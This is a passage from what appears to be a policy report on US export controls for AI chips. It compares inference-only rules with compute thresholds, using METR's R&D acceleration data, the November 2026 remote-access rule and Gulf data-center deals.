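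If the cycle worked as well for language models, Ord thinks it could greatly speed up progress and amount to a form of recursive self-improvement. But each round might take too long, or the gains might soon run out. Ord noted in October 2025 that no laboratory had yet used the cycle successfully on a language model. A developer could also improve its best internal model this way without outsiders knowing, because the EU's oversight begins only when a model goes on the European market.

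Search and play are inference, and a foreign site could do both. But it could not complete a round alone, because turning the improved play into a better network requires training. Without training, AlphaGo Zero would still have been able to search, but its network would have stayed random.

### AI research as inference

AI researchers read papers, write code, plan experiments and interpret the results. When a model does this work, it generates tokens, which is inference. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 H100s could run about 80,000 copies of the example model, each generating 50 tokens a second. These copies could design algorithms or write training software for a developer on another continent without changing any model weights at the site.

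The value of this labor depends on the length and open-endedness of the tasks that models can manage. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the model is expected to complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled humans who attempted them.

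The growth rate of time horizons looks more reliable than their exact length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, but that systematic errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models to calculate that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

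Research also requires judgment, which is harder to score. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. More attempts would help little with such tasks, because someone would still have to pick out the good attempts.

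Results from inside the companies are well below what the benchmarks suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the research priorities. But The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a 46 percent success rate on delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared company data with extrapolations from METR's chart at an 80 percent success rate. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's.

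Models with short horizons could still speed up research if they do enough of the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to measure such a speedup. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR mainly concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

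The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 may instead be a gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had made earlier. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models and before agents were good enough to help much with research. Anthropic's acceleration was about the same size. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's acceleration is weak evidence of how much research agents contribute.

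Some forecasts give research agents a much larger role. Mowshowitz writes that the speed-up at Anthropic is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and that by simple extrapolation full recursive self-improvement is less than a year away. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that its Claude models will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to automating it by the end of that year. Both extrapolations assume that recent trends will continue.

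Naam's comparison of company data with the original *AI 2027* scenario is a reason for caution. At the same 80 percent success rate, the scenario's task lengths were 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario projected. These figures are stronger evidence against forecasts of full automation than against METR's estimate, because agents can speed up research without finishing long tasks alone.

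None of this evidence comes from a site that lacks training capacity. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can all test their agents' ideas by training models, and such experiments take up much of the time in AI research. Suppose a project is half reasoning and coding and half waiting for experiments. If agents do the reasoning and coding ten times as fast, the project still takes 55 percent as long. Even infinitely fast agents would only double the pace. METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic has the chips to run the experiments. Agents at an inference-only site would have to send their experiments elsewhere, or work on problems that need no training, such as faster software for serving models.

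### What a site can do with fixed weights

For a limited number of difficult tasks, a site with good weights may have little need to train. By Ord's rule of thumb, giving the example model a hundred times the usual inference improves performance about as much as using 25 times as much pre-training, or 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The site with 10,000 H100s would take about 2.4 years to do that much training at 40 percent of peak. With extra inference, it could reach similar performance the same day, but it would produce 3.4 million answers a day instead of 340 million.

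That would be enough for a research institute or an intelligence agency, but not for a consumer service with tens of millions of users. If the larger model had five times as many parameters, it would need only a twentieth as much computation per answer as the amplified smaller model, so training it becomes more attractive as the number of users grows. Ord makes a similar point about stolen weights. A thief who wanted to offer the model to the public would gain fairly little, but one who needed a few answers about chemical or biological weapons could use a lot of computation on each.

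Agents at the site could also keep some of what they learn without training a new model, by saving working programs, proofs and notes for later copies to start from. But each new copy would have to read the notes, which would help only with problems related to those already solved. A model trained on the same material could use what it learned without that reading, and might apply it to different problems.

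More chips alone would not give the site better research judgment. The site also could not test most new ideas about training or use them to build its own model. To get a better model, it would need new weights from the American company that supplied the original ones, a developer that publishes its models openly, or a partner with a training cluster.

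## How US rules have defined the forbidden activity

US regulators have already had to define what foreign data centers may not do with American chips. Some of their rules restrict a purpose, usually training models for prohibited customers. Others are based on the amount of computing power, largely regardless of its use. An inference-only rule would restrict a purpose, but the most recent US rule is based on computing power.

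### The AI Diffusion Rule and its control on weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, revised the controls on chips and added a new one on the weights of certain advanced models. Most countries would each have received a chip quota of about 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s, while 18 close allies would have faced few limits. A country could have used its quota for either training or inference.

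The control on weights targeted the product of training. It created an export category, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Sending those weights abroad would have required a license, with exceptions for companies from the United States and its close allies. The control did not cover a model's answers, so an American company could still serve foreign customers from computers in the United States.

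Serving them from a data center in their own country was different, because the data center needs a copy of the weights. Without an exception, a company would have needed a license to send its best closed model there, while anyone could run a published model on the same chips without a license. The control would therefore have most restricted the use of foreign data centers to run American models, which supporters of an inference-only rule want to encourage.

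A developer knows roughly how much computation it has used for training, but a cloud provider may know little about its customers' work. The rule addressed this with a "red flag", BIS's term for a warning sign that a supplier must look into before going ahead. It applied to companies that rented computers to foreign customers for training models above the threshold, since those customers would probably want to take the finished weights home. BIS's general definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and a supplier cannot escape it by deliberately avoiding the facts.

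The threshold would have become outdated quickly. Within six months, Grok 4's estimated training compute was more than six times the threshold. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Egan reports, a developer in November 2026 could match a January 2025 model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP by using about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the threshold.

BIS never enforced the rule. Most of its requirements were due to apply from May 15, 2025, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster attributes the change partly to protests from industry and from US partners and allies. The regulations nevertheless stayed formally in place for another 18 months. According to the law firm Miller Chevalier (2026), BIS had to remind exporters in May 2026 that the older license requirements, including those for companies headquartered in China, still applied.

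### The May 2025 guidance on training for Chinese companies

On the day it dropped the Diffusion Rule, BIS issued a policy statement about chips used to train AI models. BIS warned that a supplier might need a license if it knew that a foreign cloud provider would use its chips to train models for companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The same warning applied to providers that already had the chips and switched them to such training, and to Americans who helped with it.

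But knowing that the chips were training a model for a Chinese company was not enough to trigger the requirement. The supplier also had to know that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, because the statement relied on existing controls on those uses and created no new ones. Few suppliers would know what their customer's customer would use the model for, and a Chinese developer of a general-purpose model might not know either.

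The statement set no minimum amount of computation, so in principle it covered a small fine-tuning job as well as a frontier run. It did not mention inference, so a data center that ran a finished model for a Chinese company was outside its terms, although the older controls on weapons and military intelligence could still apply to the chips.

This narrow approach reflected a long-standing legal position. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley explains that BIS concluded in a January 2009 opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A Malaysian data center could therefore legally rent a Chinese company the same chips that nobody could ship to China without a license. The Chinese firms that the Carnegie Endowment describes used this position to train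 models in Indonesia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Their cases show that the May guidance did little to discourage ordinary commercial training.

The release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, drew attention to the gap again in the summer of 2026. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that US officials were mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas.

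### The November 2026 rule

Under the interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, the license requirement no longer depends on what a customer is training. A supplier needs a license if it knows that its advanced chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. For example, the rule covers a data center in Norway that rents a thousand H100s to a company headquartered in Beijing. The rule applies based on where the customer is headquartered, although CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes the restrictions as applying to data centers in the embargoed countries.

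The obligation continues after the original sale. Suppose Nvidia sells chips to a Norwegian operator that has only European customers, and a year later the operator signs a large Chinese tenant. The operator must then get a license, and would need one even if it had bought the chips second-hand. According to Morrison Foerster, the common exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content does not apply here, so the operator needs a license even if its servers are mostly foreign-made.

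An operator also cannot avoid the rule by dividing one large cluster into several small ones, because the rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Data centers that already supplied more computing power than the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions".

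The rule's text is ambiguous about whether it aims to restrict inference. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the data-center restrictions are meant to hinder the training of advanced models by Chinese and other covered companies. But it later justifies the rule as a way to deny them computing power that could be used to train *or* run such models. Several of the dangers it lists, including cyber-espionage and disinformation, come from using a trained model. The license requirement follows this broader reasoning, so a chip used for inference counts as much as one used for training.

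BIS could still treat inference more favorably in licensing, because it will review applications case by case. It could approve a chatbot service and refuse a training cluster of the same size. But the company running the chatbot would have to apply first, and nothing in the rule guarantees it an easier review.

One exception does depend on purpose. Commercial recommender systems need no license because, in BIS's view, they do not pose the same threat to national security. Companies train and run these systems on a large scale. Under the exception, a Chinese video platform could train its recommender on thousands of rented chips without a license, while a much smaller training job for a language model would need one. The operator would still have to make sure that the platform did not also train a language model on those chips.

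The rule also formally removed 4E091, the Diffusion Rule's category for model weights. Sending a closed American model to a foreign data center no longer falls under a general license requirement based on training compute, so such models are easier to serve abroad. BIS can still restrict individual models by letter, as it did with Anthropic's.

### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

About 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each, reach the threshold. It takes fewer of the newer chips. Each chip in Nvidia's GB200 system has a TPP of roughly 40,000, so a rack of 72 has about 2.9 million, and four racks fall just under the threshold. If the 2,300 Blackwell chips that INF Tech used in Indonesia had the same rating, their combined TPP was nearly eight times the threshold.

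For frontier training, the threshold is very low. Assume that 760 H100s run for 90 days at 40 percent of their peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second:

760 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a fortieth of the Diffusion Rule's 10²⁶ FLOP. The cluster would need ten and a half years to reach 10²⁶, and nearly 70 years to match Grok 4's estimated training compute. A rule meant only to stop customers from using 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days could allow them about 32,500 H100s (510 million TPP), 43 times the limit BIS chose.

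The threshold still allows the training of models that were impressive in early 2025, and almost any customization of existing ones. The cluster could complete the 2.66 million GPU-hours of pre-training behind DeepSeek's R1 in just under five months. It could fine-tune the 100-billion-parameter example model on a billion tokens in about half an hour.

The same chips are a large inference service. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so generating one takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. At 20 percent of peak speed, 760 H100s could produce:

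760 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.2 ÷ (7.4 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 2.0 million tokens a second

Twenty percent is optimistic for generating text. It assumes 16-bit arithmetic, many simultaneous users and enough memory for all their conversations. At the 8 percent used for the earlier estimates, the output would be about 800,000 tokens a second, or 70 billion a day, enough for 70 million 1,000-token answers a day or for 16,000 agents working continuously at 50 tokens a second.

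BIS describes the restricted capacity as enough to train or run advanced models. The calculation better supports the claim about running them. The threshold is far too low to mark the start of frontier training, but it is a plausible point to start paying attention to a commercial AI service.

TPP is still a poor measure of inference capacity because it leaves out memory. An operator that used H200s instead of H100s could generate up to 43 percent more text for a single stream without coming closer to the limit.

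### Spreading work over several data centers

A limit on each data center hinders training more than inference, even though the rule treats them alike. A Chinese company could rent just under 760 H100s from each of twenty unrelated operators and send each country's customers to a different operator. Together, the sites could serve about twenty times as many people as one, with almost no loss of efficiency. The company would have to avoid moving requests between sites to even out the load, because workload balancing is one of the criteria for treating data centers as linked.

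Ordinary training would not work on such scattered chips, but low-communication training might. Sixteen sites just below the threshold would together have about 12,000 H100s, which could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in eight months at 40 percent of peak. Nobody has shown this method working near that scale, so the possibility is a reason to watch the linked-data-centers test but does not yet prove that the threshold fails.

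Reinforcement learning is the more immediate problem. The scattered sites could generate rollouts for a trainer in China, and each would need only the model's latest weights. It is hard to say whether this makes them "linked". They would all hold copies of the same model and work on one project, but the customer's software would coordinate them, possibly without any operator knowing about the others. The rules can hold a supplier to the combined total only if it knows, or should know, about the arrangement.

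According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may react by training at home and running inference overseas. Large inference services abroad also need a license under the rule, but they are much easier than training runs to split into pieces that don't need one. The result could look a little like an inference-only rule for China, even though Washington did not choose one.

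### Purpose and quantity compared

| Rule | What it restricts | What it leaves to inference | What a supplier must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, weights control (January 2025, never enforced) | Exporting unpublished weights trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Answers sent from the United States, and published models anywhere | How much computation went into the model, and who will receive it |
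| BIS policy statement (May 2025) | Supplying chips or help to train models for companies in embargoed countries, if the models are for weapons or military intelligence | Everything not covered by older controls | That the chips will train a model, for whom, and what the model is for |
| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | Supplying chips to data centers that give such companies more than 12,000,000 TPP | Services below the threshold, licensed services and commercial recommender systems | Who ultimately owns the customers, how much capacity they get, and which sites are linked |

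A rule that counts chips is clearer for the companies that have to comply. A cloud provider knows how many chips each customer has rented because it bills for them, but it usually doesn't know whether a customer who rents whole servers is training a model or running one. Finding out might mean inspecting private data. Under a rule based on purpose, the customer who has that information also has the most to gain from giving a false answer.

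The November rule still requires some difficult judgments. A supplier has to trace a customer's ultimate parent and anyone who has indirect access to the chips. If a Singapore company rents 2,000 H100s and offers an AI service to businesses across Asia, the data center must find out how much of that capacity goes to companies headquartered in China. But these are questions about owners and contracts, which banks and exporters already investigate, and documents can often settle them.

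Quantity rules do more harm to legitimate work. The threshold of 760 H100s is low for an AI developer but high for most other companies, so it spares small customers. Above it, a Chinese bank needs a license for a customer-service system just as a developer needs one for a training cluster. The recommender exception reduces this burden for one industry. BIS could add more exceptions, but for each one it would again have to check what the chips are doing.

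The purpose rules would have burdened such customers less, partly because they would have stopped so little. Under the May 2025 statement, a Chinese company could still train a frontier model in Indonesia as long as nobody connected the model with weapons or military intelligence. A stricter purpose rule, covering all frontier training for Chinese companies, would still not burden the bank. But to enforce it, someone would have to recognize frontier training, much of which now consists of running the model, as inference does.

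This is why recent changes in AI cause fewer problems for quantity rules. When developers move computation from pre-training to reinforcement learning, a FLOP threshold for training becomes harder to apply, but the number of rented chips stays the same. That number also includes chips used to produce synthetic data, run research agents or answer one question with a thousand times the usual computation, so the government doesn't have to decide whether any of these uses counts as training.

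But a fixed threshold also goes out of date. At the rate of progress that Egan reports, in two years a developer will be able to do as much with 12,000,000 TPP as with eight times that amount now. More efficient models will help ordinary businesses too, and these businesses may well want more computing power as they use AI more widely. BIS would then have to choose between a low threshold that catches a larger number of harmless customers and a higher one that lets more capable models through. Faster hardware will create a problem for operators sooner. A rack a little over four times as fast as today's GB200 racks would exceed the threshold on its own, so a Chinese tenant with just one such rack would need a license.

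Counting also cannot stop uses that need very little capacity. Distilling an American model through a few thousand accounts requires no rented chips, and a small site is enough for someone who needs only a few well-researched answers. Purpose rules at least make these uses illegal, which matters if investigators later find evidence.

A regulator could combine the two approaches by using a count to decide which data centers need a license and then making the license depend on what the chips do. The November rule already includes the count and case-by-case review. For an inference-only policy, BIS would need to add conditions on weight updates and a way to check compliance. Inspectors could then skip small sites and concentrate on a few hundred large ones.

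### Objections and pending legislation

The rule took effect before companies had a formal chance to object. CyberScoop reports that the 132-page document relied on the Export Control Reform Act to skip the usual notice and comment. The public has until January 19, 2027, to comment, a month before the deadline for existing data centers.

Morrison Foerster, which advises companies affected by the rule, identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers as the main subjects for comments. A company with several sites has to decide whether they form a unified whole, and whether to keep its Chinese customers' computing power separate from everyone else's. The firm also disputes BIS's statements about data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access before November, calling them significant but contestable. Operators had reason to think this access was legal, given the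 2009 and 2014 opinions, but may now fear penalties.

Others question how Washington made the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council ordered and wrote it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. BIS's specialists will still have to interpret the linked-data-centers test and judge the license applications.

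The commercial effects came quickly. AIAIAI.FYI cites SemiAnalysis's count of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that companies had delayed or canceled since the rule. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that Dell and Supermicro could not deliver servers already ordered there, and that banks suspended loans for related projects. Some operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips.

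These figures reflect more than the effect of the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. The same rule introduced license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for US-headquartered companies. Nanos and colleagues also link the halted shipments to the risk of smuggling. Either the license requirements or smuggling concerns could stop a delivery to an operator with no Chinese customers.

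In Congress, the rule's supporters want to go further. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the rule an important step in the committee's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Two bills were still on the way in December, according to Nanos and colleagues. The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) would give BIS explicit authority over remote access. The MATCH Act mainly concerns chipmaking equipment, so it would do little to change what a foreign data center may run.

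RASA matters because the November rule still regulates the movement and use of hardware. The rule requires a license to export chips for a certain kind of data center, or to change their use once they are abroad, but it does not treat every rental as an export, so it largely does not cover chips that never leave the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. A Chinese developer could need a license for 800 H100s in Malaysia but not for 8,000 in Texas. If Congress passes RASA, BIS could close this gap, and it would again have to decide whether to restrict only training or also running models.

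## Data centers in partner countries: acceptance and conversion to training

An inference-only rule works only if host countries accept it and still follow it after the chips arrive. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are the most useful test cases because each has large orders for American chips and a state-backed company with AI ambitions of its own.

### The agreements and licenses

In May 2025 the US and Emirati governments announced a data-center campus in Abu Dhabi, planned to draw 5 gigawatts of power, starting with 1 gigawatt. The Emirati company G42 is to build the campus, American companies are to operate the data centers, and only the big US cloud companies and other approved cloud providers may use the computing power (Commerce Department, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). The White House said the Emirates would in return finance American data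 centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE (KSL, *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*).

Unnamed sources gave the figure of 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein reported in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) that over the life of the deal, G42 could have bought as much computing power as 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, about four times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed it.

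The chips arrived much more slowly than that. The first approvals, in October 2025, covered only American companies such as Oracle, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). In November, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). The GB300, part of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, does arithmetic about two and a half times as fast as the H100. The Emirati ambassador confirmed in May 2026 that a first batch had arrived.

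The United States then allowed the Emirati government and certain companies to receive AI chips without a license, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) announced on July 10. The legal text, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), names G42, the related company Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Emirati government agencies also qualify, including the Ministry of Defense. Everyone else in the country still needs a license.

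G42 and Core42 lose this access on April 6, 2027, unless they "become U.S. companies" or BIS extends it. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the rule does not define that phrase. By September, G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited in TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026).

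Saudi Arabia received no such easing, and Humain's plans have shrunk. In November 2025, Humain announced that it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Its October 2026 plan with Nvidia covers about 27,000 (Hancock, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, 2026). Of the plan's 84 megawatts, 50 are for an unnamed US customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026).

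### Training under the published terms

None of the published terms stops either country from training models on these chips. The short public text of the May 2025 agreement, the Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, mentions regional demand for computing and US security standards, but not training. The November 2025 licenses depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" that the department did not publish. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank that supports the sales, asked the department to publish them because companies could not plan around conditions they had not seen.

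The July rule sets no limit on what the chips compute, although BIS's older controls on weapons and military-intelligence uses still apply. It also freed G42 from the security conditions in the licenses for its earlier shipments, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Those licenses had also limited Chinese companies' remote access to the chips. BIS's November 2026 rule has since restored a limit on Chinese customers, but it does not stop an Emirati company from training a model for itself.

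At least one US official seems to have expected frontier training in the Gulf. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* quotes an unnamed administration official as saying that "the most powerful A.I. training facility in 2029" could be in the Emirates. The article also lists details the governments had not disclosed or decided in 2025, including who could use the data centers remotely, what information Washington would receive and how it could punish violations.

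More is public about G42's own precautions. Semafor reports that its monitoring can detect changes in computing load that suggest a customer is building a very large model. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, G42 is also testing a system that uses cryptography to track every workload and would show US officials in real time who is using the chips. An inference-only rule would need a similar system. But this one is voluntary, G42 runs it, and its stated purpose is to catch unauthorized users, so a training run by G42 itself would not count as a violation.

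### Would the hosts give up training?

Much of the computing the Gulf states have planned is for inference. The Commerce Department promotes the Abu Dhabi campus as a base for serving the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 3,200 kilometers of it. In AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, G42 describes the campus as a source of fast inference for the region. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in October 2026 that the Emirates could become an exporter of intelligence instead of energy (Abigael, 2026, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*).

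Saudi officials had begun to emphasize applications over training new models even before the 2026 war with Iran, according to Just Security. Humain's history fits that account, since the company started with Allam, an Arabic language model, and has added a chatbot, its own line of computers and a product for businesses (Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026)).

Neither country has given up training, though. Just Security writes that in 2025 Gulf officials wanted the best chips so that companies like G42 and Humain could train frontier models. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute has already trained a large model, Falcon 180B, which it released in 2023. The model has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training it took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly a third of the total for the 100-billion-parameter example model.

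The hosts also have reason to want models that Washington cannot withdraw. The US export order that led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide lasted only a few weeks, until June 30 (ArentFox Schiff, 2026, in *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns*), but a ministry or hospital that had built its services on those models would have been without them in the meantime. Peng called open frontier models "essential" when G42 joined an alliance that Nvidia had started to promote them (Combs, 2026, in *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*).

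Customization is a more everyday need. Arabic makes up a small share of the text on the web, and its spoken dialects differ considerably from the written standard, so a model trained mostly on English may handle a Saudi court filing or a patient's description of symptoms badly. Developers can improve the model by fine-tuning it on local text. Fine-tuning the example model on 10 billion tokens of Arabic would take 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Running at 35 percent of peak speed, 350 GB300s (1 percent of either company's license) could do this in about five and a half hours.

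A ban on all training would forbid that work and would have stopped Humain from making Allam. A ban on frontier training alone would let the hosts keep doing nearly everything they do now. Under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the abandoned Diffusion Rule, they could train a model using 26 times as much computation as Falcon 180B. They would give up the chance to compete with OpenAI or Google, though for now that is more a goal than an existing business.

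Europe would probably find even this narrower ban harder to accept. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each to train very large models. Just Security notes that European leaders see the continent as a third technological power. France has its own AI developer, Mistral, and MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, is helping to finance a large data center for it near Paris. Even if the Gulf states accepted a ban at home, they could still pay for training elsewhere.

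The Gulf has a good record of accepting American conditions, but none of those conditions concerned training. G42 removed Huawei's equipment, cut its business ties with Chinese companies and built monitoring for US officials. According to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, the Biden administration assumed that governments would put up with license conditions to get American technology while they developed their own AI. Under an inference-only rule, they would also have to limit their own AI.

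Such a rule would also take back something Washington granted the Emirates in July. US officials could use the April 2027 deadline to ask G42 for a limit on training, but the approval for Emirati government agencies has no expiry date. Saudi Arabia is in a weaker position because Humain still needs licenses, and BIS can attach conditions to them. Just Security expects the Saudis, the Israelis and others to demand the Emirati terms, which would make stricter terms for Saudi Arabia hard to sustain.

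### From serving to training in 38 days

Suppose a host accepts the rule and later breaks it. The chips need no modification. The operator stops the serving software, connects the racks as one cluster, loads the training data and starts. Each GB300 performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. At 35 percent utilization, 35,000 of them reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over five weeks:

35,000 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.35 ≈ 3.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second

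10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 3.3 million seconds, or 38 days

The table repeats the calculation for larger numbers of chips and for Grok 4's estimated training compute.

| Chips converted | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000, one company's 2025 license | 38 days | 8 months |
| 100,000, G42's reported yearly share | 13 days | 12 weeks |
| 500,000, the Emirates' reported yearly total | 2.6 days | 17 days |

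The existing licenses are a modest risk by this measure. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy considered tens of thousands of chips manageable, and thought a Gulf company would be on its way to a frontier-scale data center if it acquired more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents within two years. A license for 35,000 GB300s covers computing power equivalent to about 88,000 H100s. If G42 received 100,000 GB300s a year, it would pass 400,000 H100-equivalents in about 19 months.

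Training a model from scratch to match Grok 4 would take one company's licensed chips eight months, but a host in a hurry would start with an already trained model. It could download an open one and improve it with reinforcement learning, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. The chips would spend most of that time generating attempts, which is inference, so they would need little conversion for that part of the work.

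### What would slow a host down

Getting training data to the site is easy. At four bytes per token, 20 trillion tokens take up 80 TB, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can deliver in 18 hours. Choosing and cleaning that text and writing problems for reinforcement learning take experienced people much longer, but a host could quietly do all of this before using any of the chips.

People with the necessary experience are scarcer. Just Security cites a workforce report which found that only about 15 percent of AI specialists in the Emirates studied in the country, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia and nearly 70 percent in the United States. Most of the engineers in the Emirates who could run a large training job are therefore foreigners, and many could leave if their employer broke an agreement with Washington. But a frontier run needs perhaps a few hundred such people, and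 a rich state can pay them very well.

Converting a site to training might require rebuilding its network if the site had slow connections between racks or a strict cap like the ones researchers have proposed. The published terms for the current Gulf sites include no such cap. Scattered sites are harder to combine, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expect that nationalizing data centers and pooling their chips would not be straightforward. They therefore prefer to divide exports among several companies. The Abu Dhabi campus divides the chips by owner but puts most of them in one place, and Just Security raised the possibility that a single national project could one day take over the whole site.

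Who operates the data center probably matters most. If Microsoft runs it, Microsoft's staff hold the administrator accounts and can stop a training job remotely. To convert the data center to training anyway, the host would have to seize the building, replace the software and learn to run the system without the people who built it. If G42 owns and operates the chips, its management only has to order the conversion.

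Washington could refuse to supply spare parts, but that would work too slowly to stop a training run. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, and about half of them came from the chips or their memory. At the same rate, 35,000 chips would have about 330 such faults in 38 days. The host could set aside 1 percent of its chips as spares and finish the run without new deliveries. The losses would be damaging over several years, at roughly 9 percent of the chips a year.

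### What Washington could do in five weeks

US officials would first have to notice that a data center had switched to training. If G42's monitoring worked as described and G42 left it on, they might know within hours. If the host switched it off, that would be a warning, though not proof of training. At a US-run site, Washington could order the American company to shut the system down. At a G42-run site, it could remove G42 from the list of approved buyers, halt shipments, tell American staff to leave and stop suppliers from providing software support. The order against Anthropic's models shows that BIS can act quickly, but none of the steps available at a G42-run site would switch off chips that already belong to someone else.

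The threat works better as a deterrent. The host would need new chips within three to five years, and only American companies can supply them in quantity. G42 has been considering AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm as alternatives to Nvidia, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025), but all three are also American. In 2025, Malaysia announced the first deployment of Huawei's AI chips outside China, which involved only 3,000 chips. The Emirates has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States and relies on American military support.

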